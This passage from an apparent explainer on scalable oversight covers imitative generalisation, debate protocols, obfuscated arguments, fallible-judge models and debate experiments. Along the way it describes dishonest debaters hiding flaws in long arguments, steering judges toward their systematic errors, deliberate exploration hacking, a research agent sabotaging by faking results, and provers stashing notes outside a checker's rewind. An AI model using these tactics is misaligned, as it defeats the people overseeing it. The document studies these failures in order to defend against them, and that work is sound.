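| Background knowledge z | Plausibility, log P(z) | Fit to the photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: people give "husky" a 20% chance | 0 | −80.5 | −80.5 |
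| "If the lower half is white, it is a husky": 90% | −25 | −5.3 | −30.3 |
| "A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf": 90% | −10 | −5.3 | −15.3 |

The second and third rows fit the photographs equally well, so an ordinary network could learn either, and if it learned the rule about snow, it would mislabel a husky on grass. The human prior determines which of the two rows is chosen.

The first row shows why the method could remove the reward for copying human mistakes. Under ordinary training, if people usually mistake huskies for another breed, a model scores higher by making the same mistake. Here the fit depends on the recorded answer, so a z that leaves people making their usual mistake loses 75 points, and a z that corrects the mistake gains 75. The final model still imitates people, but only after they have learned what they could from the data.

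The benefit depends on records that are more reliable than the judges. If the labels came from those same judges, the search would favour a z that explained their mistakes. For the SmartVault, developers could use past cases in which a later inspection showed whether the diamond was real.

People are also poor at judging how plausible a scientific claim is, let alone thousands of claims that depend on one another. Supporters reply that AI helpers can improve these judgements, and that people can adopt the network's estimates of plausibility where they think them better than their own.

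The right form for z is harder to specify. Written instructions would be hopeless for some skills. Text explaining dog breeds to a blind person would have to describe how to find edges and shapes from individual pixels. One suggestion is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, so that people can use a working "ear detector" without understanding every calculation. But the notes could be wrong. A snow detector labelled "husky detector" would predict the training photographs just as well, so people would have to notice that it responds to snow and ignores ears and fur.

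Imitative generalisation grades z by how well people can predict with it. Asking a model to explain its predictions would not achieve the same thing, because the model could give a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached them. But a z containing everything a powerful model had learned would be too large for anyone to read, so people would still need amplification, or a debate between models, to find the parts that matter for a given question.

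## How could debate reward true answers that the judge cannot find?

Amplification builds an answer up from leaf questions, so one mistake in a leaf can make the final answer wrong. In debate, one model starts by proposing a final answer and another attacks it. The two then narrow their disagreement to a single leaf question that the judge can settle.

### One path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the debate game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge then decides which model gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and both models improve by playing it many times.

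Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she resigns. Neither of them lists the beaches or the February temperatures. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was still a good enough reply to Alaska.

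The complete case for Bali is a tree containing every objection, every reply to each objection, and so on. With six turns and ten possible statements at each turn, the tree ends in a million questions. A judge who spent a minute on each would need almost two years of nonstop work. A debate follows one path through the tree, and the judge decides only the question at the end of it. The verdict is evidence about the whole tree because each side chose the statements that suited it best. Similarly, a novice who can only count the final score of a game of Go learns something about which of two experts plays better.

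Debate still bases the reward on the judge's verdict, so training still favours a model that can predict the judge. But the model now has to predict what the judge will decide after an opponent has attacked the weakest part of its answer. In the SmartVault, a model that calls the diamond safe would face an opponent that can win by exposing the rigged camera. This helps only if the opponent can find something that convinces the judge. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

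### What perfect debaters could prove

To explore which questions debate could settle, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human judge with a simple program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions it can solve within that time. If one model gives it a solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a sudoku can be completed. Each further round of debate lets it decide a wider range of questions. When the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, optimal play lets the judge decide every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

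For example, suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are actually 168. She must also say how many lie below 500 and how many lie above, and her two figures must add up to 169. The true figures are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. For a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds. If Alice had given the right total at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

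The judge doesn't have to read much either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation and Bob points to one he disputes. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed operation and three give its result and its two inputs.

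Both results assume that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge judges the final question correctly. Irving and colleagues offered their result as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained models would do.

A well-known theorem shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of anything in PSPACE, but Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that such proofs require an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody has one for human judgement. Researchers can only ask a person questions and record the answers. Under that restriction, the single-prover theorem fails but the debate theorem still holds, which is why this method needs two debaters.

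### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the game. The researchers found remedies for some dishonest tactics. For example, a debater might use an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning later, so the researchers added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know which part of the argument came under attack. They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which steps are flawed.

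Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing them. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he has a one in ten chance of choosing the right range, and after six rounds his chance of having guessed right every time is one in a million. In the prime-counting debate, Bob avoided this problem only because he had unlimited computing power.

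Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain why the quick test deserves more trust than Alice's list. They worried more about arguments in ordinary language. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. If the answer is wrong, the argument soon rests on several false claims, and the debater doesn't know which ones they are.

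A judge who samples steps from such an argument sees almost nothing wrong. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, 100 random checks will miss the flaw nine times out of ten, and the judge needs 950 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The judge cannot distrust every long and fragile argument, because honest arguments are often long and fragile too. An expert may know the answer by intuition, after seeing thousands of cases, but need a long chain of small steps to justify it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can trust only arguments that are short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They expected amplification to have the same limitation.

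### Writing the whole argument out

One reply is to forbid summaries, as in the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice cannot hide a flaw, because Bob can find it by reading through the steps. For RSA-2048, she would have to write out a check of every candidate factor, and she could never finish. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

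Human judgements vary, so the protocol also has a version in which debaters state probabilities. The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and states a 75 per cent probability that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, a group of raters examines the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

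This version works well only if small changes in the individual judgements cannot add up to a large change in the result. The proof requires that if the probability of each judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × δ. The number of human judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the argument's length, but it can still be very large. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times to measure the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. Proofs of this kind often use larger constants than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer samples.

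A more basic problem is that somebody has to be able to write out the complete argument in steps that a person could check, whereas the tree of a million leaves was useful because nobody had to write it down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own route to the answer is short.

### Making the prover find the error

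Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short path through the tree and change who has to find the mistake. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice states an answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
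3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob has got wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this for that subclaim until, in the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's next estimate.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate favours her answer. After that, she earns more only by correctly predicting whether Bob's estimate is higher or lower than his estimates in the next round, or than the human judgement at the end. Bob loses whatever she gains.

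In the RSA-2048 example, Bob says that one of the ten ranges contains a factor but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 10 per cent chance. His estimates are consistent with Alice's overall claim being false, so she can gain only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong. Whichever range she picks probably contains no factor, which makes Bob wrong by 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten in the same way, he is wrong by one percentage point in the next round, and by one part in a million after six rounds. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she earns almost nothing. Alice now loses when neither side can find the flaw, whereas Bob lost under the original rules.

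Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems. The first is that an honest Alice is guaranteed a minimum expected reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable. The second is that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has can keep her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10, since ten separate 1 per cent doubts can add up to 10 per cent. Suppose instead that two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that most studies do. That conclusion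 fails only if the subclaims about at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is only 4.

An unstable argument loses even when it is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but not unsafe, because a dishonest Alice gains nothing by making an unstable argument. It also excludes much of the reasoning in which the conclusion depends on every step, especially mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to proof-checking software and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

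Several features of the theorems limit their use to developers. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The computing power Bob may need grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her claims into very few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists by constructing him with a procedure that consults the right answers at every step, but real training would have to find him without those answers. An early version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's current authors found and corrected.

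Beth Barnes commented on the post that announced the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Irving has said that experiments since the original work were too underpowered to detect such arguments, so it remains unclear how often trained models would use them.

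### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is. He can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument. The debate then continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one.

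Suppose Alice supports a claim by citing 99 papers, and both sides agree that the claim is true if most of the papers support it. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about enough papers to have reversed the majority. The more lopsided the majority she reports, the more papers she must be wrong about, and the more likely a random check is to find one. The last column supposes that every one of six levels has the same structure:

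| What Alice says | Fewest papers she must be wrong about | Chance that one check finds one | Debates needed, on average, to catch her over six levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support the claim, and the claim needs all of them | 1 | 1% | 940 billion |
| 50 support it | 1 | 2% | 16 billion |
| 54 support it | 5 | 9% | 1.6 million |
| 66 support it | 17 | 26% | 3,400 |
| 90 support it | 41 | 46% | 110 |

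The number of debates is at most ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels and ρ is the stability measure from before. The 940 billion in the first row is also the number of leaves in the tree, so when an argument needs every subclaim, debate saves no work compared with checking every leaf.

Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas Bob in the earlier protocol had to adapt to a particular Alice. They also proved that no method that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better, because any such method needs a number of judgements that grows as ρᵈ. The stability condition therefore limits all such methods, unless researchers find structure in human judgement that they can exploit.

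If arguments must be robust anyway, the second debater may be unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and show that a single prover is enough when a small share of wrong judgements cannot change the result. The judge spot-checks some of the judgements and uses techniques from cryptography to confirm that the prover combined them correctly. If the result can survive errors in a fraction ε of the judgements, the number of checks in their most efficient version grows with 1/ε, not with the length of the computation. However, the method requires a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas debaters can split up a question as they go.

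### What else would have to be true

Good rules do not guarantee that training produces good players, or that good players are safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would need to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. It makes four main claims:

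1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. A few errors cannot cause a disaster.

The first claim fails if a model holds back. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model tries, so a debater that never uses a certain strong counterargument will never receive a reward for it. Researchers call this exploration hacking when it is deliberate. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, that is evidence that she was not holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several other ideas, including looking for signs inside the network, but say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees.

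For the third claim, the developers would keep running debates on the system's answers and actions during use and retrain it on the results. This supports the fourth claim only where a single mistake does little harm. In the sketch, the developers therefore confine the research agent to an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, reset everything afterwards, and release its report only if the report survives repeated debates. Isolation matters because a low average error rate still allows many errors in one run. An agent that takes one bad action in every thousand would take 100 over 100 runs of 1,000 actions. These might be harmless if spread evenly across the runs, but might be enough for sabotage if they all came in one.

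Buhl and colleagues do not consider the argument strong with current techniques, and wrote it partly to identify the missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, because they have mostly been attempts to justify a system after its development. In established safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

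The second claim depends on stability, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and whether the complete tree of arguments would lead to the truth if somebody could examine all of it. Some knowledge, such as an experienced researcher's sense of which experiment is worth running, may not fit into a tree like this. A dishonest debater might also define a term differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination could expose this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Finally, the judge has to be right about the leaf questions. Random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can win by steering towards the judge's systematic errors.

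## Can a protocol tolerate a judge who is wrong in unknown places?

Most proofs about debate assume that the judge answers leaf questions correctly, so their guarantees don't apply if debaters learn to steer towards questions that the judge gets wrong. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a partial remedy for cases where the judge makes few mistakes but nobody knows where they are. One debater may overrule the judge on a small share of questions, and the developers trust only claims that survive these changes to the judge's answers.

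### The judge as a function

Irving describes the judge as a function H that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people do not always answer the same question the same way. If 70 per cent of raters would call a contract clause fair, H returns "fair" with probability 0.7. A machine M represents the full procedure developers would follow if human time were unlimited. M typically splits a question into a tree of smaller questions and consults H at every leaf. Debate is a way to reach M's answer while consulting H far less often.

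The shortcut is useful only if M would give a safe answer with a real, fallible judge. M can deal with random errors by asking the same question several times, but it needs a different question to get around a systematic error. If everyone who watches the SmartVault's rigged footage believes it, M has to ask about other evidence, such as the weight on the pedestal. In a later comment, Irving noted that systematic bias can make even the full procedure unsafe, whatever the debate rules.

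Irving thought this was a lot to ask of M. More realistically, developers would have a procedure that is safe with an error-free judge, or one who makes only random errors, but unsafe with real people. They would then add an assumption about people and design a protocol that is safe whenever the assumption is true. Irving's candidate is:

probability that H is wrong about x, for x drawn from μ ≤ ε

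Here μ is a distribution that specifies how often each question comes up, and ε is a small fraction such as 1 per cent. The assumption doesn't identify the misjudged questions. Irving hoped that developers could handle mistakes in known places by other means.

### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

In Irving's version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob first chooses a classifier that marks every possible question "keep" or "reject". He may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ. Whenever the debate consults the judge on a rejected question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any other.

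If the judge is wrong on no more than the fraction of questions Bob is allowed to reject, Bob can reject exactly the misjudged questions and restore the right answers. A false claim that depends on the judge's mistakes will therefore lose to a good enough Bob. If Alice wins against the best possible Bob, her claim would also have succeeded with an error-free judge.

But Bob can also replace correct answers. If the judge is wrong on 1 per cent of questions and Bob spoils another 1 per cent, a true claim is certain to win only if its argument still holds when 2 per cent of answers are wrong. Alice's defeat therefore doesn't show that her claim is false. Irving concludes that, with unlimited computing power on both sides, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

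Deep arguments struggle to meet this standard. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 subclaims are true, and each subclaim depends on 99 others in the same way, down to the leaf questions. Bob can overturn the claim by changing this share of the leaf answers:

| True subclaims at each step | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 | 17% | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |
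| 90 of 99 | 41% | 17% | 7% | 0.5% |
| 99 of 99 | 51% | 26% | 13% | 1.7% |

At each level, Bob needs to overturn only enough subclaims to change the majority. If he may change 1 per cent of the leaf answers, an argument with a two-to-one majority survives two levels of splitting but not three.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

These figures treat every leaf question as equally likely under μ. Suppose instead that μ covers a million ordinary questions and the judge gets 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. The judge will look reliable on a random sample. But training rewards debaters for ending on questions where the judge favours them, so debates could eventually draw all their leaf questions from those 10,000. The judge would then be wrong about every question that decides a debate. Even if debaters steered only a tenth of debates to those questions and left the rest to chance,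 the judge would get about 11 per cent of the deciding questions wrong.

Irving therefore distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the distribution that trained debaters produce. Developers can always learn the second by recording the debaters' leaf questions, but they may not know the first. In either case, the judge's low error rate is still an assumption.

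If the developers measure Bob's allowance against the million ordinary questions, he can overwrite 10,000 answers. That is enough to correct every mistake, but it may also let him overwrite every leaf in Alice's argument. The protocol would then be safe but useless, because Alice could hardly prove anything. If they measure it against the 1,000 leaf questions in Alice's tree, Bob can overwrite only ten, and a robust argument can win. But the guarantee then requires the judge to be right about 99 per cent of the questions that debaters have learned to seek out.

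Measuring the judge's error rate on ordinary questions but Bob's allowance on debate questions would be a dangerous mistake, because the judge could then be wrong about all 1,000 leaves while Bob could correct only ten.

### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob's classifier needs a verdict on every question that might come up. There are about 10³⁰ possible questions just 100 bits long, so he cannot write out a list. Irving adapts cross-examination, which also relies on a copy of a debater. Once the debate has a question, the developers save a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, and use it as the classifier:

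1. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff which ones to reject, to check that the share is no more than ε.
2. They restore the snapshot after each question, so that Cliff's answers cannot depend on earlier ones.
3. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can overwrite the judge's answer only where Cliff rejects the question.

The check needs no human judgement. With a limit of 1 per cent, 10,000 samples should produce about 100 rejections, give or take 20, so a Cliff that rejects 2 per cent would stand out.

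However, Cliff has to work out a great deal before the debate begins. Irving considered building up the rejections as the debate moves down the tree, but did not know how. The same question for the judge can come up in different branches, so developers cannot simply give each branch its own share of ε. Real debaters also have limited computing power, so they can consider only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently. Irving suspected that a useful guarantee would survive this restriction, but he wasn't confident.

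Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the following month, does allow for limited computing power. But its stability condition concerns small doubts about every subclaim, whereas Irving's assumption allows a few answers to be completely wrong.

### Wei Dai's objections

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, questioned how anyone would choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions that experiments could verify, but developers have no correct answers to compare with the judge's for many of the questions they want to ask.

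Irving suggested two approaches. Developers who know μ could have larger teams with more expertise and time re-examine some of the judge's answers. If a team overturned 10 answers in a random sample of 1,000, that would suggest an error rate of about 1 per cent, but this estimate would leave out any mistakes that the team shares with the judge. Developers could also raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing" but expected to set many safety parameters this way. This second approach finds the largest error rate at which the protocol still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's actual error rate.

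Dai also worried that Bob could reject exactly the answers that matter. He imagined replacing the judge with an oracle that can determine whether any computer program eventually stops, and holding a debate about one program, T. If μ is spread evenly over all programs, the programs relevant to T make up a tiny fraction of the total. Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about every relevant program, so Alice can win only if she can prove the answer herself.

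Dai asked whether Bob chooses his classifier after seeing the question. He does in Irving's protocol, because the developers take the snapshot after the debate's question is set. Irving's reply addressed ε but not this analogy. Taking the snapshot earlier would prevent Bob from targeting one question, but Cliff would then have to anticipate the judge's mistakes on every subject. Measuring ε on the debate's own questions would also limit the attack, but would require a stronger assumption about the judge.

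### Philosophical questions

Dai and Irving discussed questions unlike any the judge has considered before. Dai feared that debate would push judges into unfamiliar territory, either by accident or because a debater had found an argument that works on people like a jailbreak. People can handle new kinds of question by reasoning philosophically, but this is slow, and once they accept a bad philosophical argument it can be hard to talk them out of it. Another participant suggested keeping the questions asked in deployment similar to those in training and continuing to train the system. Dai replied that judges could encounter unfamiliar questions during training too.

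Irving agreed with much of this. He hoped for protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from familiar ones. He also suggested formalising parts of a subject, so that people could check a specification using judgements they can make reliably, and later stages would rely on the specification instead of on people. Dai doubted that anyone could quickly become confident in such a formalisation, because formal theories of rational choice and ideal prediction had looked good at first but turned out to have flaws.

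Irving answered with an analogy from physics. Newton's theory is wrong at very high speeds and very small scales, but physicists can still use it within the range where they have tested it. Likewise, an AI might know a better theory that its overseers cannot verify, but debate could still establish that a question falls outside the tested range of their own theory. The overseers would then decline to answer that question, losing some of the AI's ability but avoiding reliance on a bad answer.

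Dai objected that people cannot formally describe where their philosophical theories are right, and that an AI that used Newtonian physics to answer every physics question would do disastrously against an adversary. Irving conceded that his approach fails if success requires perfect answers, for instance in a competition between AIs, but thought there was a chance of avoiding that situation.

A third participant separated questions that take a lot of work to answer from questions that have no correct answer, such as some in ethics. The first kind also arises in technical subjects, so debate needs a way to handle it. For the second kind, people have to decide what they want, which the participant considered a separate problem from making debate work. The distinction narrows the dispute, but a judge may not be able to tell which kind of question a debate has reached.

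### Later proofs and fallible judges

The single-prover method that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 makes a similar assumption without a separate μ, counting errors over the computation's own questions. If a computation consults the judge 1,000 times and is 1 per cent robust, its result stays the same even if any ten answers are wrong. A wrong answer can change the questions that follow, but later answers count as errors only if they are wrong for the new questions.

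Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement, because a result that depends on a few human slips means little. They suggest achieving robustness by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Neither would remove a misconception that people share. The method's spot checks would not catch one either, because they compare the prover's record with the judge's answers and so detect only a prover that misreports the judge. Chen and colleagues leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

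Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, reduced the work of checking with a technique much like Cliff. The prover prepares a record of the whole computation, including the judge's answers, and the checker restores the prover to the same saved state before asking about each entry. Because the prover has no memory of the other questions, it cannot adjust its answers to make them consistent with each other. The protection fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't rewind.

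In their test, the judge was a simple program that recognises handwritten digits. The checker consulted it about 76 times, even when the full computation would have needed 67 million consultations. The computations were robust and the judge was a program, so the test measured efficiency, not tolerance of human error.

Judging errors also complicate the protocol of Li and colleagues, which treats the judge's leaf answers as correct by definition. Catching a dishonest Alice can take thousands of debates. If the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of the leaf questions those debates reach, an Alice who answers every question truthfully will lose about 10 in every 1,000 debates, so a single loss would no longer show that she had lied.

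She could avoid those losses by predicting the judge's mistakes and giving the same wrong answers. The protocol would then reward her for simulating the judge at the leaves, although her final answer could still be true if the mistakes were too few or too scattered to overturn it.

### Modelling the judge's mistakes

RogerDearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, wanted a much richer theory of human error than a single ε. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or working beyond their expertise, and manipulation can make their mistakes predictable. He suggested that AI could research these patterns, but noted that the AI would already have to be aligned enough to want to do it well.

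*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors caused by raters' condition while they work. The judgements of raters who share working conditions may all shift in the same direction on the same kinds of prompt. Suppose raters would normally split evenly between two responses, but their shared state leads 60 per cent to choose the first. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will then score the first response higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, when the two scores should be equal.

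Developers could try to give biased labels less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, asked a language model to estimate the probability D that each human preference reflects a cognitive bias. They then multiplied the difference in reward by a reliability factor:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold for doubting a label, and k controls how sharply the weight falls around that threshold. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with a 20 per cent chance of bias gets a factor of 0.95, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02. D depends on the answer the person chose, not just on the question, so the method can keep a good answer to a question that misleads most people.

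Models trained this way chose biased answers less often, even when biased labels outnumbered correct ones by three to one. But Horter and colleagues simulated the labels, using test questions whose biases and correct answers were already known. They also needed about 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where the detector consistently got the labels backwards. The experiment does not show that a language model could recognise a bias that nobody has described or that it shares with people.

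*Can we trust the judge?* proposes a similar detector for debate, which would block suspicious subclaims or warn the judge about them. It also suggests scoring judges with a measure from signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology. The score is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where the hit rate is the share of true subclaims the judge accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false subclaims the judge accepts, and z converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A judge who accepts 84 per cent of true subclaims and 16 per cent of false ones scores about 2, while one who accepts 95 per cent of both scores zero. The proposal has no experimental results, and the author doubts whether a detector trained on psychology experiments would recognise manipulation in free-form arguments.

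An observer cannot detect some biases from behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a person who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees the choices but not the outcomes. If an option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the person overlooks a quarter of the successes, the option will seem to succeed 60 per cent of the time. The person will then behave exactly like an unbiased person for whom the true rate is 60 per cent, and the observer cannot tell the two apart however many choices the observer sees.

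Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against one's beliefs, is easier to expose. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues identify it as a problem for scalable oversight. An observer can test for it by making a person's favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will abandon the option, but someone confident enough to discount the failures will keep choosing it. The test doesn't work on the person who overlooks successes, because that person notices every failure. To test judges of AI output in an equivalent way, developers might plant errors in the work the judges review, but only where the developers already know the right answer.

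*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback according to what the judge believed had happened. When people praised the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, they showed that they valued grasping. A developer who knew about their mistaken belief could therefore reward real grasping instead of the misleading pose.

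In this model, a score is the sum of the features the judge believes are present, each multiplied by how much the judge values it. Suppose a judge gives 10 points to a video that seems to show a grasp and 4 to one that seems to show a grasp and a scratched table. The developers can infer that a grasp is worth 10 to the judge and a scratch −6. If the first video really showed an empty hand and an undamaged table, its corrected score is 0.

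If the judge never notices scratches, developers cannot learn from the judge's scores how bad scratches are. Lang and Forré call a belief model "complete" when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity. They prove that developers can replace an exact model of the judge's beliefs with a more general one, as long as it is complete and can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. They suggest building the general model from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tested this.

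Even with a perfect model of the judge's beliefs, the developers could not correct the score without knowing what really happened in the video. For the SmartVault, they would need to know whether the diamond is still there.

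## Do debates help real judges?

To test whether debate makes judges more accurate, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer but someone else can. In the usual approach, called sandwiching, non-experts answer questions with an AI's help and researchers score their answers against those of experts. Julian Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that if an oversight method lifts non-experts to expert level, then experts using the same method might be able to supervise a model that surpasses them.

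Many experiments create the gap artificially with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters have read the story and can show certified quotations from it to the judge, who has not read it. Anyone who has read the story counts as an expert.

Researchers then compare debate with simpler procedures. In direct answering, the judge answers without help. In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Researchers usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, but in open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

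Whether debate seems to help can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model is right 75 per cent of the time. A judge who always believes it will score 75 per cent in open consultancy, but only 50 per cent when researchers assign the answers. If judges are right 70 per cent of the time after a debate, debate will look better than assigned consultancy but worse than open consultancy.

### Stories the judge has not read

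Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, without debate. People who chatted with a language model while answering exam questions and questions about long stories did better than either people or the model working alone. The first debates about such stories lasted only one or two turns and did not make judges significantly more accurate.

Results improved with better debaters. In 2023 Michael and colleagues hired half of New York University's debate team, and judges who had not read the stories did significantly better after a debate than after a consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got the same result with language models as debaters, and their judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Judges became less accurate as consultants got better at winning, though Michael notes that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90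 per cent of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a follow-up with a better-calibrated judge, in which training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points and training consultants brought no similar gain.

The judges in these experiments lacked information that a debater could show them. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, so some of the benefit probably came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. The SmartVault would also be harder to judge than a hidden story, because nobody could certify a debater's statement about what the vault's predictor has worked out, the way a quotation from a story can be certified.

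### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had weak language models judge stronger ones on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat either open consultancy or letting the judge answer directly. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges did better with debate when the model's own answer was wrong, but worse when it was right.

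Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps in this setting. In their version, a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, in which the solver must produce exactly the right grid.

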